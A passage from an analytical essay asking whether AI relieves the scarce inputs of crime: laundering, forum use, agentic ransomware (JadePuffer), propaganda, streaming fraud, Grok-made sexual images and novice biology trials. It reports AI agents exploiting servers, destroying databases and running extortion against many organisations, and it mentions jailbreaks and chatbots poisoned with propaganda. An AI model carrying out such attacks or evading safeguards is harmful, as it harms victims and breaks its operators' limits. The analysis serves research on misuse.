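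Even if launderers make little use of AI, that would not show that laundering is scarce, because criminals may also do without AI where older software already works well. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reports in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) that it has seen no AI in the movement of ransoms from wallet to wallet. It thinks the likely reason is that swap services and mixers (which pool many people's funds to hide where they came from) had already automated the work.

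TRM Labs puts the bottleneck one step later, when cryptocurrency is converted into ordinary money and somebody has to pass an identity check or lend a bank account. Offenders use AI at this step to fake identity documents. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since its software helps exchanges and investigators monitor these conversions. The distinction is still useful because "laundering" covers both steps, and cashing out may limit offenders even if moving funds between wallets does not.

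### Why laundering posts get the most replies

The number of comments on Dread posts looks like better evidence that cash-out is difficult. The typical laundering post gets four comments, compared with three for posts on hacking, stolen data or fraud methods and two for posts on forgery or banks. If one laundering post and one hacking post are picked at random, the chance that the laundering post has more comments is 16 percentage points higher than the chance that the hacking post does. The gap is 34 points when a laundering post is compared with a post about banks.

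Sundriyal and colleagues suggest three explanations. Each laundering problem may be different, since it depends on the source of the money, the country and how long the owner can wait. A mistake can mean frozen funds or a trail for the police, so people may want their plans checked. Or the community may be small enough that members feel they should answer each other. Only the first two explanations fit the idea that laundering is a hard step. Nobody has yet analysed the threads closely enough to choose between the three.

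Long discussions might also show where AI could help next, because chatbots are good at giving the case-specific advice people ask for. Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if AI ever becomes useful in this part of the business, it will help with laundering first. Advice would help most with planning, though, and would not supply a bank account.

In the forum data, only 259 accounts posted about both banks and laundering, compared with about 892 expected if users had chosen their communities at random. Just 89 of the 50,761 accounts were active in all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage. This is consistent with few people working on both ends of a fraud, and most offenders needing a partner or a paid service to finish the job. But people who already have a launderer may not need to ask strangers about laundering.

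### What forum users have gained from AI

Hughes and colleagues covered a much wider range of forums. They searched an archive of more than 100 million underground posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language instructions). The search returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

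Hughes and colleagues chose some threads at random, some by topic and some with the help of a language model. The threads chosen with the model's help were mostly long discussions of vibe coding, and on their own would have given what the researchers call a "wholly misleading" picture. The random sample showed that other uses of AI were far more common than vibe coding.

They found little sign that AI had helped unskilled people get into cybercrime. Beginners had never needed to write their own tools, because ready-made scripts circulate free or at low prices. These scripts were already good, which left little room for AI to improve on them, and beginners got more out of them than out of a chatbot. When a chatbot's code failed, beginners often did not know enough to tell what was wrong. Experienced programmers saved some time, mainly on problems they would previously have searched the web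 to solve.

Chatbots marketed to criminals were a disappointment. Most threads about them were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. The apparent developers of one such product eventually complained about the press coverage and said the product was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. After late 2024, users also struggled to find jailbreaks (instructions that get a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards) that lasted longer than a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards work, at least by making large-scale misuse more trouble than it is worth.

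In a later sample, which runs to July 2026, forum users began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, as the legitimate software industry was doing. They used it mostly for ordinary programming, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. It also became common for users to announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they could not make money from it. We would expect such threads if AI gave a large step uplift with no pass-through, meaning that it made projects much easier to build but did not raise earnings. But people who did make money have less reason to post, so we cannot tell from the threads how often these projects fail to make money.

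AI had made a real difference in search manipulation, social media bots and romance scams. All three already depended on automation and high volume at low cost before chatbots existed.

Search manipulators build websites, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising revenue. From 2024 they complained that this income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google had begun to put AI summaries above its results. Many responded by using models to write more pages. AI made the pages cheaper to produce, but they became harder to make money from because readers' attention, which models cannot produce, was scarcer. Some have started trying to get chatbots to recommend their clients' brands, partly by planting material on sites such as Reddit.

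Bot operators use models to make automated accounts sound more human, but they still have to introduce the automation slowly and by hand, or the platform will ban the accounts. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have also seen many more discussions of phone farms and of residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Both help operators get around platforms' limits on accounts per device. One would expect roughly this pattern when content becomes nearly free, because demand rises for the other inputs used with it.

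Romance scammers have tried using AI for conversation, voice cloning and faked video. Some report good results, including one who answers messages in a cloned voice to win trust. Others say victims have grown suspicious of anything that looks automated, and lonely people can now talk to a companion chatbot instead. Some forum members advise charging more for conversations with a real person. If they are right, widespread AI use makes human contact a scarcer and more valuable input. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' study trusted a model more than a person, but they believed both partners were human, and that belief may become harder to sustain.

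Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services to run servers, manage networks of infected computers or cash out. They argue that if AI had transformed this work, somebody would be selling tools or guides for it, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is weaker for AI than for other technologies, because a general-purpose model can spread through a criminal trade without anyone selling a special version. For example, when users asked for a bot that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the mainstream companies' products, which could already do most of it.

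The forums are also open to anyone, so they mostly show what small operators do. The scam-compound staff who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day are unlikely to discuss their work there. The forums therefore provide fairly good evidence that AI has done little for beginners, but much less evidence about organised syndicates.

### JadePuffer, an extortion attack by an AI agent

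Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. After breaking in, the attacker still has to keep the decryption key, give the victim a way to pay, convince them that paying will help, and turn the payment into usable money.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published what it considered the first documented case of "agentic" ransomware, in which an AI agent carries out the attack. An agent is a model that can run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. Sysdig named the operator behind the attack JadePuffer.

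Clark thought a model was in charge for several reasons. The attacker's code was full of plain-language comments explaining each decision, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent issued more than 600 separate sets of commands and adapted them when they failed. After one failed login, it diagnosed the fault and sent a working correction in 31 seconds. It also acted on ordinary written text on the target machine, which a fixed program would not have done.

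However, the attack was badly flawed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so a victim who paid would have recovered nothing. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

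TRM Labs treats the case as evidence for the bottleneck, saying that JadePuffer solved how to run an attack but not how to make money from it. That conclusion seems too strong. Losing the key was a programming mistake, and a Bitcoin address costs nothing to create, so neither fault shows that the operator lacked a scarce input. The attack never got far enough to test whether the operator could launder a ransom.

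The operator fixed the problem with the encryption key within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a second attack through the same Langflow server, with the same contact email in the ransom note. This time the agent used a purpose-built program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, and protects the key so that the operator can recover it. The agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts to get the program running on the main system in less than five and a half minutes.

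The extortion method had changed less. In the new note, the attacker told victims to send an email and wait up to 48 hours for payment instructions. Clark found no payment website and no sign that the attacker had copied any data, so the only pressure on the victim was the encryption. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE ransomware targets AI* (2026) adds that the researchers reported observing only one session and had no evidence that the program had been used elsewhere.

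How much of the first attack the agent did itself is disputed. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Sysdig's researcher says that the model's own decisions drove the attack from end to end, but also that a person chose the victim, set up the servers and pointed the agent at its target. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, which suggests that somebody had obtained it earlier.

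Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes a more sceptical analyst, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. Walton stresses that a human directed the agent, and thinks the lost key and the lack of the operator's own Bitcoin address suggest an amateur. The ransom note did contain a Bitcoin address, so his point about the address holds only if it belonged to someone else. Walton was speaking two weeks before Sysdig described the second attack, whose custom software looks less like an amateur's work.

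These accounts are compatible if the operator supplied the target, the servers and the password, and the agent did the technical work in between. That would still be a large step uplift. If Walton is right about the operator's skill, AI also helped a beginner past a barrier to entry, which Hughes and colleagues rarely saw on the forums. But a single operator is only weak evidence against their finding, which is based on thousands of threads.

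The first attack also did serious damage. The encrypted records could not be recovered even if the victim paid, and the deleted databases could not be restored without a backup. Clark estimates that rebuilding a single specialised AI model would cost a target of the second attack between $75,000 and $500,000. A bottleneck at the payment stage limits what attackers earn and, in the long run, probably how many people keep attempting extortion, but it does not protect the victims of those who try.

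### One offender and seventeen organisations

According to TRM Labs, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a 2025 case in which an offender used the company's coding agent to run almost an entire extortion operation against at least 17 organisations. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

This was data extortion, in which the attacker threatens to release stolen information. It avoids the problem that spoiled the first JadePuffer attack because there is no decryption key to lose, and it still puts pressure on a victim with good backups. The offender instead needs data that the victim badly wants to keep private and a believable threat. The model apparently helped with most of the work of getting both.

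The shortage of money mules that seems to have held back password thieves would matter much less to an extortionist who receives $500,000 in cryptocurrency, because there is only one payment to launder. One reliable contact may be enough, and someone who collects a few large ransoms a year can wait for a safe opportunity to cash out. Converting a large amount of cryptocurrency into ordinary money still carries a risk of being caught.

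The figures are the amounts demanded, and if none of the 17 organisations paid, the offender earned nothing. The case shows that one person with a model can make credible demands on many organisations, which used to take a team. It does not show how much the victims paid or whether the offender was able to keep the money.

### What reported losses show about AI

In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. This total may overstate how much AI added to fraud losses, because some victims might have lost just as much to a scammer working from a script. But it also leaves out the losses of many people who never find out that a machine was writing to them.

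Investment scams, the type whose proceeds Jingliang Su helped launder, cost people who complained to the FBI $5.8 billion in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2025, according to TRM Labs. This 24% rise is evidence against a fixed supply of ways to receive money, because scammers evidently found ways to take in another $1.4 billion. It is not evidence that AI caused the increase, since more people may have reported their losses, for example, or the syndicates may have hired more staff.

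Over roughly the past year, the number of investment scams that TRM Labs tracks grew by 164%, far faster than the losses reported to the FBI. If both figures covered the same scams over the same period, the average scam would be earning less than half what it did before. That would be consistent with AI making scams easy to launch while victims or receiving accounts remain limited. But the periods differ, and TRM Labs may also have counted more scams because it got better at finding them.

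TRM Labs says that the share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. This includes "AI-branded lures", such as fake investment platforms that claim to trade with AI, which a scammer can advertise without using a model. Of the crypto scams with active websites, 17% claim to sell AI products. The company also reports that losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that this comes from a very small base and a single very large report.

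Its overall index of AI adoption in crypto crime is 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. The score combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime it is used in, and how advanced the use is. None of these measures money, so the index could rise without any increase in the amount stolen.

Comparing the incomes of gangs that use AI and gangs that don't would not settle the question either, because successful gangs are likely to be early buyers of any new tool. They have the money and staff to experiment. Gangs that use AI could therefore earn far more than the rest even if the tools were worthless. A fair comparison would follow the same gangs before and after they adopted AI, or match adopters with gangs that had been doing equally well beforehand.

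### More attacks without more income

The number of cryptocurrency thefts can grow much faster than the amount stolen. TRM Labs recorded 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 in the same period of 2025. It thinks AI contributed by making flaws in published code easier to find and exploit. About 4% of the hacks accounted for roughly 75% of the losses. The largest thefts began with attackers deceiving or compromising people, and two that the company attributes to North Korea made up most of the total losses.

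To illustrate the effect of this concentration with invented numbers, suppose hackers steal $100 million, with $75 million coming from a few large thefts and $25 million from many small ones. If the number of small thefts doubles and nothing else changes, the number of hacks almost doubles, but total losses rise by only a quarter, to $125 million. An AI tool that helped with the large thefts would matter far more, even if it hardly changed the number of incidents.

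Figures on software flaws need similar care, because the number of flaws exploited can rise while the percentage stays the same. If the number of recorded flaws doubles in a year and attackers still exploit about 1.4% of them, they exploit twice as many as before. Whether the harm also doubles depends on which flaws they exploit and what they can do once inside.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the business school MIT Sloan withdrew a working paper after security experts ridiculed it for lack of evidence. The paper, written partly by executives of a security company, had claimed that AI played a significant role in most ransomware attacks. TRM Labs reports that the number of active ransomware groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, but describes AI tools only as a potential reason.

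Total ransom payments were flat or slightly down in 2025. If they were flat, the average group's income fell by about 17%. This is the clearest sign in the loss figures that easier attacks do not automatically bring in more money. It does not point to cash-out as the reason, because a ransom counts as paid when the victim sends it, before anyone tries to launder it. A shortage of launderers would therefore not directly reduce the total, but it would fall if more victims refused to pay or paid less. For ransomware, the scarce input may be victims who are willing to pay, whom a model might help attackers find or pressure but cannot replace.

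## Propaganda, streaming fraud and sexual images: material, accounts and audience

Propagandists need people to see a message and, in most cases, to believe some of it. They usually have no stolen money to launder, so a shortage of ways to cash out does not hold them back. Someone who uses bots to collect music royalties needs plays, which don't have to come from people. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of an acquaintance needs a photograph of her, but can do harm even if only one person sees the image. AI makes the content cheap to produce in all three cases, but how much harm follows depends on accounts, audiences and source material.

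### Making disinformation and spreading it

Kapoor and Narayanan stated the bottleneck claim most directly in 2023, writing in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it", and that AI had not changed this. In their view, generative AI cut propagandists' costs without giving them new capabilities. They concluded that watermarks and detectors for AI content would address a problem that didn't exist, and preferred to strengthen older defences such as fact-checking.

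They returned to the subject after a year of elections, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The 78 cases came from a database of AI use in the 2024 elections compiled by the magazine WIRED. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it never came to more than a few hundred dollars. (Four of these were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases of political communication.)

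In one of the best-known cases, a caller used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and the caller still had to reach voters by telephone. US regulators already had rules against such calls, whether or not they used AI, and fined the person responsible $6 million.

The review is good evidence that AI gave little step uplift for a single fake video or recording. It is much weaker evidence about distribution, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how many people saw each item. A few hundred dollars is also a small sum for one recording, but a campaign of a thousand items at $300 each would cost $300,000. A database of known cases probably favours striking videos over large amounts of ordinary text, where a language model saves the most work.

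### Demand for misinformation

What people want to read and are prepared to believe may also limit the spread of misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that more misinformation will spread only if people currently want more than they can find, and considered this unlikely. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small group of very active people consumes most, and they differ from other users in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in having better access. Attention is also finite, so a new false story mostly competes with old ones.

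The demand argument is distinct from the distribution argument, though Kapoor and Narayanan use both in their 2024 review. If reach was the limit, giving a propagandist 10,000 accounts that no platform will ever delete should greatly increase the propagandist's influence. If demand was the limit, the accounts will mostly show more of the same material to people who already agree with it. The remedies differ too, since removing fake accounts does nothing about distrust of the news.

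Simon and colleagues also cite research suggesting that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content, because people see so little misinformation. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for each misleading one, a 1% rise in reliable reading adds half an article, and misleading reading has to rise by 50% to match it.

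This calculation is about the overall balance of what people read, but many propagandists have narrower aims. A single false story that reaches legislators before a vote could do damage without changing that balance. Simon and colleagues also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and say the effects could be worse elsewhere.

They set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people on social media and later feed them misinformation. Scam compounds now use ChatGPT every day to build trust with victims, although they want money rather than votes. People may give hours of attention to someone they believe is a friend, so limited attention hinders this approach less than it hinders a flood of posts.

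### A Russian propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that was part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until 20 September, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and some of the published articles contained the model's notes about its instructions.

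After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months beforehand. The operators had been copying articles for free, but they could only use ones that already had the right slant, and the few partisan sites that DC Weekly relied on published a limited number. A model could rewrite a mainstream report to be cynical about NATO or favourable to Donald Trump. So slanted articles may have been the scarce input for this part of the operation, and the model supplied them.

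Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, so a site with one single-topic article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The switch to more varied sources is better evidence that the range of topics grew.

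The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles on the war in Ukraine, taken from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the operators published far more without a measurable loss of quality, using a model that is now several generations old. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site in the same month.

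The researchers did not measure whether more people read the site. Its known successes were invented stories, such as one claiming that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated this on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine to people who followed links to these stories. If so, publishing 2.4 times as much of it would not necessarily have spread the yacht story further.

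An earlier Russian operation also suggests that reach depends on having pages and groups with an audience, not just on publishing a lot. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at their peak around the 2016 US election. They posted through 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week, but Wack and colleagues describe wide sharing only for particular invented stories.

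Easily generated content can still help with distribution indirectly. Losing an exposed site is less of a loss when a model can fill its replacement with news in a few days. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the people behind it quickly set up several similar sites.

### What cheap accounts imply

If distribution is the bottleneck, fake accounts may not be the scarce part of it, because University of Cambridge prices for text-message checks suggest that they are very cheap. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced this price index, covers 197 countries. The global average price is $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok.

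The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At $0.10 each, verifying them all would cost $114. The true cost would be higher, because some verifications fail and platforms delete accounts. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the network used a supplier as bad as the first, paid for every failure and had to replace all its accounts every week, it would still spend only about $28,000 a year on verification, which is little for a government.

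By the price test for a binding input, access to accounts probably does not limit a state's propaganda on these platforms. Moderation and the difficulty of winning an audience are more likely limits. A writer for Lawfare who helped to expose a network of covert pro-American accounts reports that the network had AI-generated profile photographs, front media outlets and coordinated tweets, but almost no audience engagement.

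Propagandists can also buy the appearance of an audience. In a 2022 study that the University of Cambridge cites, ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Fake views help only if real people trust a popular post more, or if the platform responds by showing it to more of them.

Messaging apps are a partial exception. Verification costs an average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram. Users of both apps can see the country of another user's phone number, so an operation aimed at one country's voters needs local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. This suggests that local numbers get somewhat scarcer before elections, though an increase of about 15 cents is unlikely to stop an operation.

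AI may help fake accounts avoid removal. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* argues that language models could change the distribution of disinformation as well as its production, because platforms filter a lot of material by its text and operators could tune a model to get past the filters. Smaller platforms that depend on such filters would suffer most. Large ones also check network addresses, devices and behaviour, which better writing does not disguise. In Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein say that misused slang often exposed older fake accounts, and that AI may let operators run fake personas that respond to people at scale.

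In 2026, Hughes and colleagues observed growing interest in phone farms, which fits the view that text is no longer bot operators' main difficulty. Governments may face different problems, and some have been slow to benefit from AI even in producing material. NBC News's *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) describes a study by the analytics company Graphika of nine influence operations, including ones it linked to China and Russia. All nine had increasingly adopted generative AI, but they often used it badly.

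### Chatbots as a new way to reach people

Propaganda can also reach people through a chatbot's answers, without any fake accounts. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. In late 2025, the Washington think tank FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about three international conflicts, with a request to cite sources, and found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the responses (FDD, 2026).

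The second figure depends on a broad definition. FDD counted any citation of outlets such as Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, even though a chatbot can cite such an outlet for an accurate fact. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users come across propaganda, because the researchers chose topics on which it was likely to appear.

Still, this route is a problem for the distribution argument. It requires a large number of web pages that chatbots will find and use, and a model can write web pages. To the extent that the route works, AI supplies some of the reach that Kapoor and Narayanan thought it could not. It does less to overcome a lack of demand, since somebody still has to ask a chatbot the question.

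### Michael Smith's songs and bots

Fake plays are of limited use to a propagandist, but a musician can earn royalties from them. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. According to *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (Novaknown, 2026), the accounts played his songs billions of times and earned him $8,091,843.64. If "billions" means at least two billion, he earned at most about 0.4 cents a play.

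Prosecutors said Smith needed so many songs because a streaming service would notice an unknown song with an enormous number of plays (The Washington Times, 2026). In one month of 2023 his bots generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that is about 400 plays each, or 13 a day.

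The scheme is close to the case of fixed proportions:

plays that escape notice = min(plays the bots can generate, songs × plays one song can have without attracting attention)

Suppose a song can get 500 plays a month (an invented figure) before anyone investigates. A musician with 100 songs could then hide only 50,000 plays a month, worth about $200 at 0.4 cents each, however many bots he has. With 200,000 songs he could hide 100 million, but his bots could produce only 80.9 million, worth about $324,000.

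On these numbers, AI made nearly all the difference to the fraud's profits, because it supplied songs, the scarce input, to someone who could get plenty of bot accounts. The general argument predicts the reverse. But the songs would have earned almost nothing without the bots, since there was no sign that the public wanted them. An evaluator who tested only the music generator would have had no reason to expect an $8 million fraud, while studying only the bot accounts would not have explained why they had become so much more profitable.

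The need for money mules limits many fraudsters, but Smith could do without them because his money came as royalties for songs registered as his. His main obstacle was fraud detection by the companies that paid him. A distributor flagged his plays as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would remove his music, but he denied any wrongdoing and the payments continued for about six years.

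He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8 million. On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

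AI music has become common since Smith began. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, for the first time. By October the service was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent.

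These figures imply that genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer, even though uploaders can produce half of all new music with AI. This estimate is rough because it applies the 2025 fraud rate to the latest share of plays and treats "up to 85%" as the actual rate.

Deezer causes some of that gap by excluding tracks it identifies as AI-generated from its recommendations, so they would get few plays even if people liked them. The company also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. It cannot count the tracks that the software misses.

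*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports, however, that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low bar, but it means that AI music reaches real people, many of whom don't know it. In a survey for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none, and in an earlier survey, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Recommendations, which Deezer controls, therefore seem to limit the audience for AI music more than its quality does.

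Deezer also pays no royalties on plays it detects as manipulated. For anyone copying Smith in 2026, songs are almost free and bot accounts are cheap, but the scarce input is probably plays that a streaming service will accept as real.

### When a generated face is enough

For a long time, making a fake profile meant using somebody else's photographs. Hughes and colleagues describe an established trade in which people pose as someone else in romantic or sexual chats, using ready-made "packs" of pictures and videos. These packs are useful because a suspicious target will ask for more than one photograph.

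A generated face can replace a stolen one if the target only needs to believe in an attractive stranger. It can be better than a stolen one, because the operator can produce new pictures on request and nobody can find an original owner online. The forum member who won trust with a cloned voice also used an invented "model face". He could supply a photograph of the person with their name, and occasionally a live video call. For this kind of deception, AI lets people make source material they once had to steal or buy.

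Faces are then no longer scarce, and the other inputs matter more. In late 2023, forum members discussed making money from AI-generated influencers, and one predicted that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail. He said the successful company was just a marketing firm with fake followers, bots and money to spend on advertising. His figure is a guess, but the same reasoning applies to AI music.

A real person's likeness is still necessary when the deception depends on who that person is. The New Hampshire call would not have worked with the cloned voice of an unknown man. A real person's likeness can also be necessary when customers are paying for contact with a real person.

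A sexual image made without consent harms the person it depicts, so the offender needs a real person's likeness. One ordinary photograph may be enough, so the material is seldom scarce. The main arguments about disinformation don't apply here, because the offender doesn't need a large audience or have to convince anyone that the image is real. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves named non-consensual deepfake pornography in 2023 as an urgent problem that the focus on disinformation was drawing attention away from. Simon and colleagues pointed out that it harms women even if it does not scale up.

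### Grok on X

In early 2026, users of X (formerly Twitter) made sexualised and violent images of real people with its built-in AI image generator, Grok. Hughes and colleagues write that X had promoted the generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions, and that the episode led to calls to ban the platform. This is a hard case for the argument that non-AI inputs limit misuse, because several of those inputs became easier to get at once.

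People could already make such images in 2023, when a forum member was selling AI-generated nude images of women for $1 each or 90 for $75. The table compares a service of that kind with Grok on X.

| Input | Stand-alone service in 2023 | Grok on X in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | A paid specialist with a model that lacked effective safeguards | Built into a mainstream platform, with no special skill needed |
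| Photograph of the victim | The customer had to find one and send it | Often already on the platform |
| Audience | The customer had to find one | The platform's own users, who might include people who knew the victim |

Hughes and colleagues take the paid service as a sign that safeguards on mainstream models worked to some extent, since people would not pay for something they could easily do themselves. They suggest tracking the price of such images to measure how well safeguards work. This is reasonable, although some customers may have paid because they didn't know free tools existed, and the price can also fall because more sellers enter the market.

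The comparison supports one conclusion fairly well. Because the capability had been on sale for more than two years, its existence alone cannot explain what happened in 2026. Ease of use, access to photographs or a ready audience must have made a difference. It is much harder to say which of them mattered most. Suppose that the number of harmful images people make and share in a month depends on two things, with these invented figures:

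| | Images hard to make | Images easy to make |
|---|---|---|
| No audience attached | 100 | 400 |
| Audience attached | 150 | 2,000 |

Moving from the top left cell to the bottom right adds 1,900 images. If the easier generator comes first, it adds 300 and the audience adds 1,600. If the audience comes first, it adds 50 and the generator adds 1,850. Both splits are correct, because each input increases the other's effect. Researchers can observe only two of the four cells, since the stand-alone service resembles the top left and Grok on X resembles the bottom right. The other two cells could hold quite different numbers and the total would be the same.

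The episode therefore does not justify blaming the model alone or the platform alone. A count of images would not settle the question either, because fifty pictures might show fifty victims or one, and a picture saved privately does a different kind of harm from one that the victim's colleagues see. Changing one input at a time would give better evidence. If X stopped Grok from posting its images publicly but left the generator unchanged, a large fall in the number of people depicted would suggest that the audience had driven much of the demand. If the number hardly fell, easy generation would be the more likely cause.

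## Biology: model advice, bench skill and materials

A biological attack requires a laboratory, materials and someone who can work with them, and a chatbot cannot supply any of the three. Biology has therefore become the standard example of misuse that information alone cannot complete. For years, though, most public research on AI and biology tested people only on written work, such as plans and answers to questions. In 2025 two teams had novices work in real laboratories, and their results are harder to interpret than they first appeared.

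### Why the argument is mostly about skill

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which international controls restrict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological threats have no such obvious point of control, because they start from substances that are abundant in nature and the equipment is common and available to people with modest resources. The paper therefore treats skill as one of the main barriers. Materials can still be a limit, for example when companies that make DNA screen their orders. But the debate about AI concentrates on skill because that is the input that advice might replace.

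Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, describes biologists learning such details by watching a colleague and then teaching the next person. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) lists three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge is spread across a team whose members have complementary expertise. A model trained on enough text could plausibly supply much of the weak kind. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

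Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, in effect treating them as complementary inputs. But it also expects models to substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. If that is right, the general argument fails because its fourth premise, that AI cannot supply the scarce input, is false.

### The Active Site trial

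The largest test so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance.

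Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, set five tasks. Three of them formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code, although the virus in the trial was a safer one that cannot reproduce by itself. The table combines their main result with the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

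| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
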